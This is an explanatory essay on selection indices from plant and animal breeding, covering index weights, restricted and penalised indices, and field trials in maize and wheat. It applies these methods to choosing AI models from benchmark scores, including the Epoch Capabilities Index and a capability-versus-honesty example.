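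Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa point out that the selection index is a multiple regression of merit on the measurements. An ordinary regression requires observed values of the variable it predicts, but the index does not, because genetic theory supplies the covariances. Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) calls the correlation between index and merit the accuracy of selection. The expected gain is the intensity times this accuracy times the standard deviation of merit, so a selector can compare two indices for the same goal by their accuracy alone.

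The selection index in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) requires the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of every trait, plus a phenotypic and a genetic correlation for every pair of traits. An index of two traits needs 8 numbers, and an index of ten traits needs 120.

### Weight without economic value

In *Selection Indices for Population Improvement Programmes*, Geraldi works through an example with 40 maize families. The breeder wants more grain, and the number of tassel branches has no value in itself, so the economic values are 1 for yield and 0 for branch number. Heritability is 0.80 for branch number but only 0.38 for yield, and the genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.72.

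P contains the variances of the measurements, 4.70 for branch number and 315.7 for yield, and their covariance, −9.30. The covariances with true yield are −15.25 for branch number and 119.7 for measured yield. Solving for b gives a weight of −2.65 on branch number and 0.30 on yield. The weight on branch number is about nine times as large only because yield varies over a much wider range. Per standard deviation, the weights are −5.7 and 5.4, so branch number counts slightly more than yield even though it has no value in itself.

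If the breeder keeps the best 8 of the 40 families, the predicted rise in yield is 6.55% from selecting on yield, 6.52% from selecting on branch number and 8.56% from selecting on the index. One of the families the index picks is not among the best 8 for either trait. The index's predicted 31% advantage over direct selection is probably optimistic, because it is based on estimates from the same 40 families.

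The index does so well here because genes and growing conditions affect the two traits differently. The raw correlation between the traits is only −0.24, but splitting it with Walsh's formula gives a non-genetic correlation of about +0.44. Good soil seems to give a plant both more branches and more grain, whereas genes for high yield are associated with fewer branches. A family with a high yield and many branches therefore probably got some of its yield from good plots, so the index lowers its score.

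van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, reports calculations by Thompson and Meyer that show how much this matters. They took two traits with heritabilities of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of 0.5. If the environmental correlation is also 0.5, measuring the second trait adds nothing to the accuracy for the first. If it is −0.5, the second trait raises the accuracy by 40%.

A measurement can deserve a nonzero weight in the index even when it has no correlation with the target. Suppose an automatic grader's score has a correlation of 0.6 with the true quality of a model's answers. The grader tends to give longer answers higher scores, so length has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, but it has no correlation with quality. With both measurements in standard deviations, the best weights are 0.8 on the score and −0.4 on length, which raise the correlation with quality from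 0.60 to 0.69. Length is useful here only because it accounts for part of the grader's error. If length instead had a correlation of 0.3 with quality, its best weight would be zero.

### Two benchmarks

With two benchmarks and one target, the matrices reduce to school algebra. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two scores with the target's true value, and ρ the correlation between the scores. In standard deviations, the weights are

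b₁ = (r₁ − ρ r₂)/(1 − ρ²) and b₂ = (r₂ − ρ r₁)/(1 − ρ²)

and the squared correlation of the index with the target is b₁r₁ + b₂r₂. The table takes r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.5.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Weights | Best index | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 and 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 and 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.597 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 and −0.21 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

When the benchmarks correlate at 0.7, the second one adds almost nothing. The best index correlates with true performance at 0.61, against 0.60 for the better benchmark alone. The plain average does slightly worse than the better benchmark, as it does whenever the correlation between the two benchmarks exceeds about 0.68. When they correlate at only 0.2, the index reaches 0.71, and a company using it to choose among ten models would gain 1.10 standard deviations of true performance, instead of 0.92 with the better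 benchmark alone.

A buyer choosing a second benchmark should consider both how well it predicts the target and how little it overlaps with the first. A new benchmark that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target is very useful if it tests something different, but nearly useless if it is another version of the first.

The negative weight in the last row looks odd but is correct. If two models have the same score on the better benchmark, the one with the lower score on the other benchmark is expected to do slightly better on the target, because less of its score on the better benchmark comes from factors that affect both benchmarks but not the target. A company should be reluctant to act on such a weight, since it depends on small differences between correlations that nobody knows exactly.

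### Holding one trait fixed

A selection index maximises total merit, even if some individual traits worsen. Van der Werf gives an example with cattle, where the breeder wants heavier calves but counts each extra kilogram of daily feed as a loss equal to the gain from 4 kg of weight. Heavier animals tend to eat more, with a genetic correlation of 0.5 between weight and feed intake. At a selection intensity of 1, the best index adds 6.68 kg of weight and 0.28 kg of daily feed. Feed intake still rises because the extra weight is worth more than the extra feed.

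A breeder who won't accept any rise in a trait can use a restricted index, which uses the best weights among those that give the index zero covariance with the trait's true value. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa trace the method to Kempthorne and Nordskog. With van der Werf's figures, the restricted index adds about 4.76 kg of weight without increasing feed. The total monetary gain falls by 14%, from 5.55 to 4.76 units.

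The restriction has the same effect as valuing each kilogram of feed at about −9.2 instead of −4 in the ordinary index. In a desired-gains index, the breeder specifies the changes wanted in each trait, such as two units of one for each unit of another, instead of economic values. Van der Werf warns that such targets can imply quite extreme economic values, and recommends calculating those values before accepting the targets.

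A developer who wants a more capable model without losing honesty has the same problem. Suppose there are ten release candidates. Scores on a capability benchmark correlate at 0.8 with true capability, and scores on an honesty test, such as how often the model admits that it doesn't know, correlate at 0.7 with true honesty. True capability and true honesty correlate at −0.4 among these candidates, perhaps because raters preferred confident answers during training, and the errors of the two tests are independent. The expected changes from picking the top candidate, in standard deviations of the true values, are as follows.

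| Selection on | Weight on honesty score per unit on capability score | Capability | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score alone | 0 | +1.23 | −0.49 |
| Best index for capability | −0.14 | +1.24 | −0.62 |
| Index restricted to no change in honesty | +0.46 | +1.03 | 0 |
| Desired gains of two to one | +0.86 | +0.74 | +0.37 |

The best index for capability counts honesty against a candidate when honesty has no value in a and is negatively correlated with a trait that does. This follows from the formula, even if nobody wants a less honest model. A developer who fits weights to predict capability using every available test result could get such an index without noticing.

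Holding honesty fixed reduces the gain in capability by 17%. It is the right choice if one standard deviation of honesty is worth about 0.62 of a standard deviation of capability. The loss grows steeply as the conflict between the two traits strengthens. If both traits could be measured perfectly and had a correlation of r, the restricted index would keep √(1 − r²) of the gain, which is 92% for a correlation of −0.4 but only 44% for −0.9. If capability and honesty are positively correlated, a restriction to zero change would prevent an improvement in honesty that selection for capability would produce anyway, so the developer should require only that honesty not fall.

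The guarantee is weaker for a developer than for a breeder. Zero covariance means honesty doesn't change on average. A breeder who crosses dozens of selected plants gets close to that average, but a developer releases a single model. Under normality, that model's honesty is no better than a random candidate's, so it is below average half the time. The weights also depend on the assumed correlation. If the true value is −0.6 instead of −0.4, the same weights lower honesty by 0.26 standard deviations.

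A minimum standard for each trait may suit the developer better than a selection index. *Plant Breeders' Perspectives on Improving Yield and Quality Traits* describes this method, called independent culling, in which a plant must reach a set level in every trait. Breeders can apply it in stages, for instance by testing seedlings for disease in a greenhouse and growing only the survivors in the field. Independent culling tends to discard a plant that is outstanding in one trait and mediocre in another, and Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa cite several comparisons in which an index gave a larger gain in total merit. But those comparisons assume that enough of one trait can always make up for a lack of another. If a model below some level of honesty is unusable, however capable it is, merit isn't a weighted sum and the minimum standard is the more sensible rule. Because the test is noisy, the developer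 should set the pass mark somewhat above the level needed.

### Errors in the weights

The discussion so far has assumed that the correlations are known. In practice, breeders use estimates, but the index is only guaranteed to be optimal when it is calculated from the true values, as Iowa State University notes. Van der Werf distinguishes the best possible response, the response predicted from the estimates, and the response the breeder actually gets. The predicted response can be higher than the best possible response, which the actual response can never exceed.

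The genetic correlations are the least reliable estimates in the index. *Plant Breeders' Perspectives on Improving Yield and Quality Traits* explains that they have larger standard errors than raw correlations because breeders compute them from several variances and covariances, each with its own error. They are also known to be inconsistent from one generation or trial to the next. Using raw correlations instead can also mislead breeders. In one raspberry population, fruit weight had a raw correlation of −0.33 with antioxidant activity, but a genetic correlation of 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. An index built on the raw correlation would have unnecessarily sacrificed fruit weight to protect antioxidant activity.

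In the two-benchmark example, a small error is enough. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.7 with each other and a company estimates their correlations with the target from 20 models. The standard errors are then about 0.15 and 0.17, so an error of 0.1 in each estimate is not unusual. The last column of the table uses a penalty explained below.

| Estimated correlations with target | Accuracy the company expects | Accuracy it gets | Accuracy with penalised weights |
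|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 (correct) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In both of the lower rows, the fitted index does worse than the plain average, which gives 0.597 regardless of the estimates. The middle row is more misleading because the company expects an excellent index but gets one that is worse than the first benchmark alone.

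Larger errors can do more harm. In one of van der Werf's examples, the target has a heritability of 0.1 and the second trait 0.5, and the genetic and environmental correlations are both 0.5. Using the second trait with the correct figures raises accuracy by 8%. Wrongly assuming a genetic correlation of −0.2 and an environmental correlation of 0.2 lowers accuracy by 26% compared with ignoring the second trait. According to van der Werf, Sales and Hill found that the loss depends critically on the heritability of the target and much less on the correlations or the heritability of the second trait. They concluded that a breeder with very poor estimates may do better to select on the target alone.

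The oldest remedy for estimation error is the base index, which Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa credit to Williams. Its weights on the measured traits are just their economic values, so the breeder doesn't have to estimate heritabilities or correlations and can't get them wrong. But the base index gives no weight to a purely secondary trait, which has no economic value of its own. In Geraldi's example, tassel branches would get a weight of 0 and the breeder would select on yield alone, losing the whole advantage of using an index.

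Penalised indices keep the secondary traits and restrain the weights. Breeders need them because of sensors. A hyperspectral camera records the light a crop reflects in many narrow bands of wavelength, and each band is a possible secondary trait. *Multi‐trait/environment sparse genomic prediction using the SFSI R‐package* explains that with thousands of such traits the ordinary formula overfits. It finds weights that match accidents in the data, and the resulting index has a low heritability and predicts poorly. Lopez-Cruz, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized selection indices for breeding value prediction using hyper-spectral image data*, therefore choose the weights w that minimise

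½ w′Pw − w′G + λ [α Σ|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σwⱼ²]

Here G is a single column because there is one target. Without the last term, the solution is the ordinary index, P⁻¹G. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on absolute values makes many weights exactly zero, so the index uses only some of the bands. The penalty on squares shrinks all the weights and keeps closely related measurements from getting large weights of opposite sign. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two penalties.

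The last column of the table above uses the squared penalty alone, with λ = 1. This penalty barely reduces accuracy when the estimates are correct, and in the other two cases it recovers a good part of the accuracy lost to the errors. With the penalty on absolute values and λ = 0.1, a company using the estimates in the middle row would drop the second benchmark, and its accuracy would be 0.60. A selector usually picks λ by trying several values on candidates left out of the fit, which requires some candidates with known results on the target.

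### Benchmark averages and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The closest AI equivalent of a base index is the plain average of benchmark scores. It treats each benchmark as if it were valuable in itself, and it needs no estimates. However, averaging raw scores gives more influence to benchmarks on which scores vary more. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one benchmark and 5 on another, the first has four times the influence on the ranking. Dividing each score by its benchmark's standard deviation fixes this. An average also counts near-duplicate benchmarks several times, so coding makes up three quarters of an average of three coding tests and one writing test.

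Missing scores are a further problem. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a model that has taken only hard ones will have a low average. The Epoch Capabilities Index was designed for this. Epoch assumes that every model has a single level of capability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to a large table of scores with many gaps. The zero and the unit of the scale are a matter of convention.

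Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170 and slopes of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark is placed at 160 on the same scale, and a model that scores 50% on the harder one is placed at 170. These two models have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only because other models have scores on both, which establish the difference in difficulty.

How informative a benchmark is about a model depends on the benchmark's slope and on how close the model's capability is to the benchmark's difficulty. At a score of 50%, one more point of capability raises the expected score by 2.5 percentage points. At 98% it raises it by only 0.2, so a nearly solved benchmark has little influence on the ranking of the best models, an adjustment that a plain average does not make.

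This procedure doesn't use the target. Epoch's weights depend on how well each benchmark follows the scale that all of them share, whereas Smith–Hazel weights depend on how well each benchmark predicts what the selector wants. The two sets of weights can conflict. Suppose benchmarks A and B both test coding and correlate at 0.8, while benchmark C tests whether a model can follow a long brief and correlates at 0.2 with each of them. All three correlate at 0.5 with performance in a company's work.

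| Method | Weights on A, B and C (A = 1) | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|
| Smith–Hazel index | 1, 1, 1.75 | 0.66 |
| Plain average | 1, 1, 1 | 0.65 |
| Single common factor | 1, 1, 0.05 | 0.54 |

The common factor is similar to Epoch's model, but simpler and linear. It gives C almost no weight because C does not follow the pattern of the majority, which is the same reason the Smith–Hazel index gives C the most weight. Epoch's fitting method differs in detail, but it also tends to give such benchmarks little weight, since a benchmark that does not follow the common scale gets a flat slope. The separate index for software engineering partly addresses this problem, because a company can choose a common scale closer to its own work.

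The Epoch index can still be a reasonable choice. When benchmarks all correlate strongly, any sensible set of positive weights gives nearly the same ranking, and the index then has the clear advantage of handling missing scores. Researchers would still need to measure performance on real work to know how well the index predicts it.

### Too few measurements of the target

P is easy to estimate for AI models because hundreds of them have public benchmark scores. Estimating G requires models that have both benchmark scores and results on the target. If the company runs the benchmarks and the target evaluation separately, so that their errors are independent, it can estimate G from the raw covariances, but it still needs enough models with both kinds of data.

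Benchmark scores alone can't determine how well each benchmark correlates with the target. Suppose a company knows that its two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and even that the first correlates at 0.6 with the target. The second benchmark's correlation with the target could still be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99, so its best weight in the index could be strongly positive, zero or negative. Testing a thousand more models on both benchmarks would not narrow that range.

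A handful of target results doesn't reduce the uncertainty much either. With 20 models, the worse of the two benchmarks in the example would look better about a quarter of the time. It would take around 160 models for the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 to reach two standard errors. Few companies will ever try that many models on their own work, and most of the models would be obsolete before they finished.

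Adding benchmarks makes overfitting worse. If a company fits weights for ten benchmarks to the target results of 20 models, the index will explain 10/19 of the variance in those results on average, a correlation of about 0.7, even if none of the benchmarks is correlated with the target. With 19 benchmarks, it will fit the 20 results perfectly. A penalty on the weights reduces the overfitting but adds no information, and with so few models the company can't reliably choose the penalty or check whether the index works on new ones.

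Estimating fewer weights makes more sense. The company can treat a standardised average, or the Epoch index, as one measurement and a short trial on its own work as the other. In the earlier example with ten models, selecting on a benchmark gains 0.83 standard deviations and selecting on a single direct trial gains 0.77. The best index combining the two gains 1.01. Dividing each score by its standard deviation and adding the results with equal weights also gains 1.01, so the company loses practically nothing by not estimating the weights.

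## Field trials of secondary traits

Most of the field evidence on secondary traits consists of predictions. Researchers grow a set of lines, estimate each trait's heritability and its genetic correlation with yield, and put the estimates into the formula for relative efficiency, without selecting anything. In fewer studies, breeders select parents, grow their descendants and measure the realised response, which is the change in yield. One set of trials can produce predictions for every trait measured, but any error in an estimated correlation carries over into the prediction. Selection experiments avoid that problem, but they take years and usually cover only a few traits in a few populations.

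### Maize without nitrogen fertiliser

Bänziger and Lafitte's *Efficiency of secondary traits for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments* is a prediction study based on 19 experiments that CIMMYT, an international research centre for maize and wheat, ran in Mexico between 1986 and 1995 on plots that received no nitrogen fertiliser. Besides yield, the experiments recorded the anthesis-silking interval (ASI), ears per plant, leaf chlorophyll concentration, and leaf senescence (dying back).

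The broad-sense heritabilities and genetic correlations in the table are averages over the experiments. The relative efficiencies come from putting these averages into the formula for correlated response, and they assume equal selection intensity. The last column gives the fraction of lines a breeder would have to keep when selecting on each trait to gain as much yield as by selecting on yield itself and keeping one line in 10.

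| Trait | Heritability | Genetic correlation with yield | Relative efficiency | Fraction to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain yield | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Ears per plant | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1 in 36 |
| ASI | 0.52 | −0.47 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Leaf senescence | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Leaf chlorophyll | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.21 | out of reach |

(The positive correlation for leaf senescence suggests that a high score meant leaves that stayed green.)

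ASI and leaf senescence both have a higher heritability than yield, yet selecting on either would achieve only about half the gain of selecting on yield directly. Efficiency is proportional to the correlation but only to the square root of heritability, so raising heritability from 0.46 to 0.60 multiplies efficiency by only 1.14. Selecting on ears per plant comes closest to matching direct selection, despite the trait's slightly lower heritability, but ears per plant is also a component of yield. Breeders can't count the ears until they have formed, so using this trait saves some harvesting work but not much time.

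These are averages, and direct selection worked better in most of the experiments but not all. A breeder could occasionally do better with a secondary trait, but would have to know beforehand in which season it would work better.

Bänziger and Lafitte also combined all the traits in a Smith–Hazel index and predicted that selecting on it would give a gain in yield 14% larger, on average, than selecting on yield alone. To get the same gain from yield alone, a breeder who keeps one line in 10 would have to keep only about one in 17. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, assuming the index weights and the predicted gain come from the same estimates.

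Leaf chlorophyll, and sometimes ASI, carried information about differences in growing conditions within an experiment, which an index can use to correct the yields.

### Predictions under drought

Ziyomo and Bernardo's *Drought tolerance in maize* (2013) compared selection on secondary traits with direct selection under drought. The trials used hybrids between a common partner and each of 238 inbred lines descended from a single cross. The hybrids grew at several locations in Minnesota in 2009 and 2010, with and without managed drought. Drought reduced mean yield to 52% of the control. The heritability of yield was 0.37 under drought, with a standard error of 0.08, and 0.60 in the control plots.

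Ziyomo and Bernardo considered ASI, leaf senescence, leaf chlorophyll, and yield in the control plots as criteria for indirect selection. They predicted that none would beat direct selection on yield under drought.

Secondary traits are most likely to outperform direct selection when the target has low heritability, so the result is informative. Even a trait measured without error would need a genetic correlation above 0.61 with yield under drought to do so. Yield in the control plots would need a correlation above 0.79. If the heritability under drought is one standard error lower or higher than estimated, the threshold for control-plot yield becomes 0.70 or 0.87.

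Genomewide selection was the only method predicted to beat direct selection, with a relative efficiency of 1.24. Breeders read DNA markers in each line (998 in this case) and use lines with known yields to estimate how much each marker raises or lowers yield. They then predict a new line's yield by adding up the effects of its markers. Since marker readings contain hardly any noise, the prediction resembles a secondary trait with a heritability close to 1. An efficiency of 1.24 then implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the prediction and true yield under drought.

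Genomewide selection still requires breeders to measure the target, because they estimate the marker effects from drought trials. But they can use those measurements to select among many more candidates, and they can complete several cycles of marker selection in a year. If two marker cycles take as long as one field cycle, genomewide selection gives more gain per year provided the relative efficiency of each marker cycle stays above 0.5. That efficiency could well decline from cycle to cycle, since crossing gradually breaks up the associations between markers and genes.

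Selecting on some newer measurements also works nearly as well as selecting on yield itself. *In-Season Predictions Using Chlorophyll a Fluorescence for Selecting Agronomic Traits in Maize* concerns the faint light that chlorophyll gives off when a leaf is lit. Selecting on predictions from the whole curve of this light over time was 92% as efficient as selecting directly for yield. Selecting on predictions from a set of summary figures was only 39% as efficient, so the summary figures seem to leave out much of the useful information.

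### Why the anthesis-silking interval looked so useful

ASI has a relative efficiency of only about 0.5, but its popularity is easier to understand when it is compared with the other traits in the trials of Bolaños and Edmeades, who examined many characteristics that ought to help a plant survive drought. The raw correlation with yield under drought was −0.27 for canopy temperature, −0.18 for leaf rolling, 0.17 for leaf chlorophyll and −0.11 for leaf senescence. Genetic correlations were generally similar. Some of the traits were fairly heritable, but none of those that indicate a better water supply inside the plant predicted yield well.

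ASI had a raw correlation of −0.53 with yield. Only the numbers of ears and kernels per plant had stronger correlations, at 0.77 and 0.90, and those are components of yield. ASI therefore had the strongest correlation among the traits a breeder could observe at flowering.

The estimated genetic correlation made an even bigger difference. In a paper published in Spanish, Bolaños and Edmeades reported that under several kinds of stress ASI had a higher heritability than yield, and that the genetic correlation between them approached −1.00. At that correlation, any trait more heritable than yield is a better selection criterion than yield itself. With heritabilities of 0.5 for ASI and 0.4 for yield, the relative efficiency of selecting on ASI would be 1.12. With the same heritabilities and the correlation of about −0.6 from the larger collection of 50 trials, it would be 0.67.

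The strongest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true correlation, which may explain part of the difference. ASI also predicted yield less well in later breeding populations.

Bolaños and Edmeades also found that yield fell by about 10% for each extra day of ASI, up to eight days. Dry patches of soil may cause part of that association, so breeding for an interval one day shorter could raise yield by less than 10%.

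The case for indirect selection is stronger for ears per plant than for ASI. Under severe drought, the genetic correlation between ears per plant and yield approached 0.9, and the heritability of yield was about 0.4. At those values, selecting for ears per plant would raise yield more than selecting for yield directly if the heritability of ears per plant exceeded 0.49.

### Realised gains from selecting on several traits

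CIMMYT's breeders raised yields under drought while using secondary traits. *Selection improves drought tolerance in tropical maize populations* (Edmeades, Bolaños and colleagues, 1999) describes three maize populations. The breeders put La Posta Sequía and Pool 26 Sequía through three cycles of selection among the offspring of self-pollinated plants, and Tuxpeño Sequía through eight cycles of selection among families that each came from a single pair of parents. Researchers measured the gains in five trials with drought and five with plenty of water.

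| Population | Gain per cycle under drought | Gain per cycle with ample water |
|---|---|---|
| La Posta Sequía and Pool 26 Sequía | 0.26 t/ha (12.6%) | 0.12 t/ha (1.5%) |
| Tuxpeño Sequía | 0.08 t/ha (3.8%) | 0.04 t/ha (0.5%) |

The gains under drought came without any loss of yield in good conditions. The plants put less of their growth into their stems and more into their ears, without growing more in total. This shift fits the view that a short ASI is a sign of a well-supplied ear.

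Chapman and Edmeades (1999), in *Selection improves drought tolerance in tropical maize populations. II*, measured how the other traits changed under drought. In each cycle of selection among self-pollinated offspring, ASI fell by 22.0%, the number of fertile ears per plant rose by 8.9% and the number of grains per fertile ear rose by 6.3%. The weight of individual grains did not change. Tassels had 5.9% fewer branches, and the area of dead leaf grew by 2.7%, although breeders usually want leaves to stay green.

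Chapman and Edmeades found a correlation of −0.89 between ASI and yield across the entries they compared, but these included successive cycles of the same breeding programmes. When a programme raises yield and shortens ASI in every cycle, the two will correlate strongly across cycles whether or not the shorter ASI contributes to the higher yield. Breeders choosing between lines of the same generation need the correlation among those lines, which Bolaños and Edmeades put much lower.

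The breeders selected on yield and secondary traits together in all three populations. The trials show that the combination worked, but not how much yield would have risen if the breeders had selected on yield alone. To find that out, they would have to split one population into three groups, selected on yield alone, ASI alone and both, keep the same fraction of plants in each, and grow the groups beside unselected plants for several seasons.

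Later trials support the claim that the gains were real. *Phenotypic assessment of genetic gain from selection for improved drought tolerance* crossed lines from different selection cycles to a common partner, tested the hybrids, and confirmed a gain in La Posta Sequía and another CIMMYT population, both with and without drought. *Genetic assessment of maize (Zea mays L.) populations selected for drought tolerance* estimates the gain for La Posta Sequía under drought at 0.16 t/ha per cycle.

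### Selecting on one trait at a time

A few experiments separate the traits. Lafitte and Edmeades (1994), in *Improvement for Tolerance to Low Soil-Nitrogen in Tropical Maize*, used divergent selection, in which breeders keep both the highest and the lowest families for a trait. If the trait has a genetic effect on yield, the two groups should differ in yield when grown side by side. Because both groups grow in the same season, a good year can't be mistaken for a genetic gain.

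Lafitte and Edmeades formed such groups for yield and for several correlated secondary traits, then tested them with and without nitrogen fertiliser. Selecting directly for yield on unfertilised soil produced the highest yields there.

On unfertilised soil, leaf chlorophyll had a genetic correlation of zero with yield, although its raw correlation was between 0.45 and 0.74, high enough to make it look like one of the best secondary traits available. The raw correlation arose because plants on a patch with more nitrogen are greener and also produce more grain. When the breeders selected on chlorophyll, they achieved between 0% and 21% of the selection differential, compared with 32% to 58% for yield.

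Bolaños and Edmeades also selected in both directions on secondary traits in one population and tested the results under drought. Cool leaves, delayed senescence, a short ASI and erect leaves all gave some advantage. The advantage was greatest when the breeders combined these traits with yield in a single index.

The most direct comparison of realised gains is in bread wheat. Mahdy, Ashehri and colleagues (2022), in *Direct and Indirect Selection for Grain Yield and Grain Weight*, started with 100 families under drought and another 100 under normal irrigation, all from a cross between two Egyptian varieties. In each environment they chose the 20 best families for yield per plant and the 20 best for the weight of 100 grains, and kept the best plant from each family. They reduced each group to ten families the next season and measured the result in the third. The table shows the gain in yield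 over the average of the two parent varieties.

| Selection on | Drought | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per plant | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Grain weight | 15.5% | 11.1% |
| Ratio of indirect to direct gain | 0.86 | 0.69 |

(The abstract gives 16.04% for the indirect gain under irrigation, but that is the figure for direct selection.)

Direct selection for yield again worked best, but selection for grain weight worked far better than theory predicts. Before selection, grain weight's genetic correlation with yield was −0.04 under drought and 0.07 under irrigation, so selecting for it should have changed yield very little.

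The most likely explanation is the baseline, because Mahdy and colleagues had no unselected control and measured gains from the parents. The families came from an earlier round of selection, and the published variances imply that they already yielded about 5% more than the parents' average under drought and 7% more under irrigation. Allowing for this difference lowers the ratio of indirect to direct gain to about 0.81 under drought and 0.45 under irrigation. Even these ratios may be too high, because the baseline for each season is only two varieties with three plots each. If the parents happened to do badly in the final season, both groups would appear to have gained.

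The two selected groups can be compared with each other without using the baseline. Under drought, the families selected on yield produced 8.17 grams per plant and those selected on grain weight produced 8.00, a difference of 2%. Under irrigation, the difference was 4%. Mahdy and colleagues tested each group's gain over the parents but not the difference between the groups, so either difference could be due to chance.

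They also conclude that selection greatly changed the genetic correlations between traits. Under irrigation, for example, the correlation between grain weight and yield rose from 0.07 to 0.50 in the group selected on grain weight. But the second figure comes from only ten families and has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the rise is weak evidence that the correlation changed.

### The test environment as a proxy

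A breeder who measures yield itself may still be selecting indirectly if the trial field differs from the fields where farmers will grow the crop. Differences between lines can change with the environment, which geneticists call genotype-by-environment interaction. Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, showed that breeders can treat yield in two environments as separate traits and use the genetic correlation between them. Falconer expected indirect selection to outperform direct selection only rarely, and thought that only a great increase in heritability could justify it.

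Interaction can leave the order of the lines unchanged if they only differ less in one environment than in the other. *Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) gives the example of ten lines of a tobacco species grown at different sowing dates and planting densities. Between the two most extreme environments, only 7 of the 45 pairs of lines changed order in height, and the genetic correlation was 0.93. A breeder could select in either environment and keep much the same lines.

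The same review covers an experiment in which researchers selected mice for growth on either a normal or a low-protein diet. After five generations, the realised genetic correlation between growth on the two diets was only 0.25 to 0.29, so most of the progress on one diet did not carry over to the other. Across 21 comparisons in fungi, mice, pigs and beetles, the direct responses in the two environments always added up to more than the correlated ones.

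*Efficiency of high-nitrogen selection environments for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments* (Bänziger, Betrán and Lafitte, 1997) examined whether maize breeders can select on fertilised plots for farmers who have little fertiliser. The study analysed 14 trials with either no nitrogen or 200 kg per hectare. The heritability of yield was 29% lower without nitrogen, because the genetic differences shrank while the noise stayed about the same. This gives fertilised plots a modest advantage, but by the formula, selecting on them is better only if the genetic correlation between yields with and without nitrogen exceeds about 0.84.

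The correlation between yields on fertilised and nitrogen-poor plots was generally positive, but it fell as the nitrogen shortage worsened. Bänziger, Betrán and Lafitte predicted that selecting on fertilised plots would be significantly less efficient than selecting on nitrogen-poor plots when the shortage reduced yield by more than 43%. Selecting on fertilised plots may still be somewhat worse at smaller reductions, where the difference is not statistically clear.

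*Efficiency of indirect selection for grain yield in maize* (2020), a later study of lines from five crosses, also favours selecting under low nitrogen, even though the genetic variance of yield fell by 17% under moderate nitrogen shortage and 63% under severe shortage.

These are predictions, but Ceccarelli and Grando (1991) measured actual results in *Environment of selection and type of germplasm in barley breeding*. They compared several hundred breeding lines with known selection histories. One cycle of selection at low-yielding sites produced five times as many lines that beat the best standard variety there as one cycle at high-yielding sites did.

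The 43% threshold probably doesn't apply to other species or stresses. The low-protein diet reduced the mice's growth by only 16%, yet the genetic correlation was far too low for indirect selection to work well. By contrast, *Variation for Nitrogen Use Efficiency Traits in Wheat Under Contrasting Nitrogen Treatments* found a genetic correlation of about 1 between the yields of 48 wheat varieties at high and low nitrogen. Heritability was 0.92 at both levels, so a breeder could select equally well at either.

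Correlations can also depend on whether breeders test lines or hybrids made from them. In *Phenotypic and genome-wide association analyses for nitrogen use efficiency related traits*, the correlation between maize yields at high and low nitrogen was close to 0.70 for the lines but below 0.50 for the hybrids.

An environment can be a good proxy even when it looks quite different from the target. Lafitte and Bänziger (1997), in *Maize population improvement for low soil N*, report that five cycles of selection under low nitrogen raised yields under those conditions by 84 kg per hectare per year. Four other populations, selected under drought, gained an average of 100 kg per hectare per year under low nitrogen. The populations were different, so this doesn't prove that drought is the better test. Lafitte and Bänziger suggest that selection under drought made the plants abort fewer ears and keep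 their leaves alive longer, both of which would also help when nitrogen is short.

Even the target environment may change from year to year. González-Ribot, Opazo and colleagues (2017), in *Traits Explaining Durum Wheat (Triticum turgidum L. spp. Durum) Yield*, grew 185 types of durum wheat in Chile with limited irrigation for two seasons. The plots received almost the same amount of water each season, 263 and 275 mm, but at different times. Yields in the two seasons were not significantly correlated, so selecting directly on yield in the first would have been of little use in the second. Heading date, plant height and grain weight did correlate between seasons, but González-Ribot and colleagues concluded that no trait could replace yield and recommended secondary traits as an aid, mainly in early generations.

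### Benchmarks unlike the conditions of use

A benchmark often differs from real work as a fertilised trial plot differs from a poor farmer's field. The benchmark's tasks are short and clearly stated, and the model has everything it needs. Tidy coding exercises may be a more reliable test than a trial on a company's old and badly documented software, but the added reliability helps only if true performance on the two kinds of task is closely correlated.

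The company can't infer that correlation from the drop in average score between the two kinds of task. Suppose three models score 85%, 80% and 75% on the exercises. If they score 45%, 40% and 35% on the company's software, the average halves but the model that did best on the exercises is still the best. If they score 35%, 45% and 40%, the average also halves, but the model that did best on the exercises is now the worst. In the maize trials, larger yield losses were associated with lower correlations, so a large drop in scores is a good reason to check the ranking, which the company can only do by running several models on both kinds of task.

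Making the benchmark harder than real use is not a general solution. Some breeders believe that selecting for high yield under bad conditions best improves overall performance. Mahdy and colleagues interpret their larger gains under drought this way, but they tested each group only in the environment where they had selected it. In Falconer's 1990 review, selecting against the environment, such as for fast growth on a poor diet, changed average performance more than selecting in the same direction as the environment in 14 of 21 comparisons, and less in 5. Falconer found no theoretical reason to expect this.

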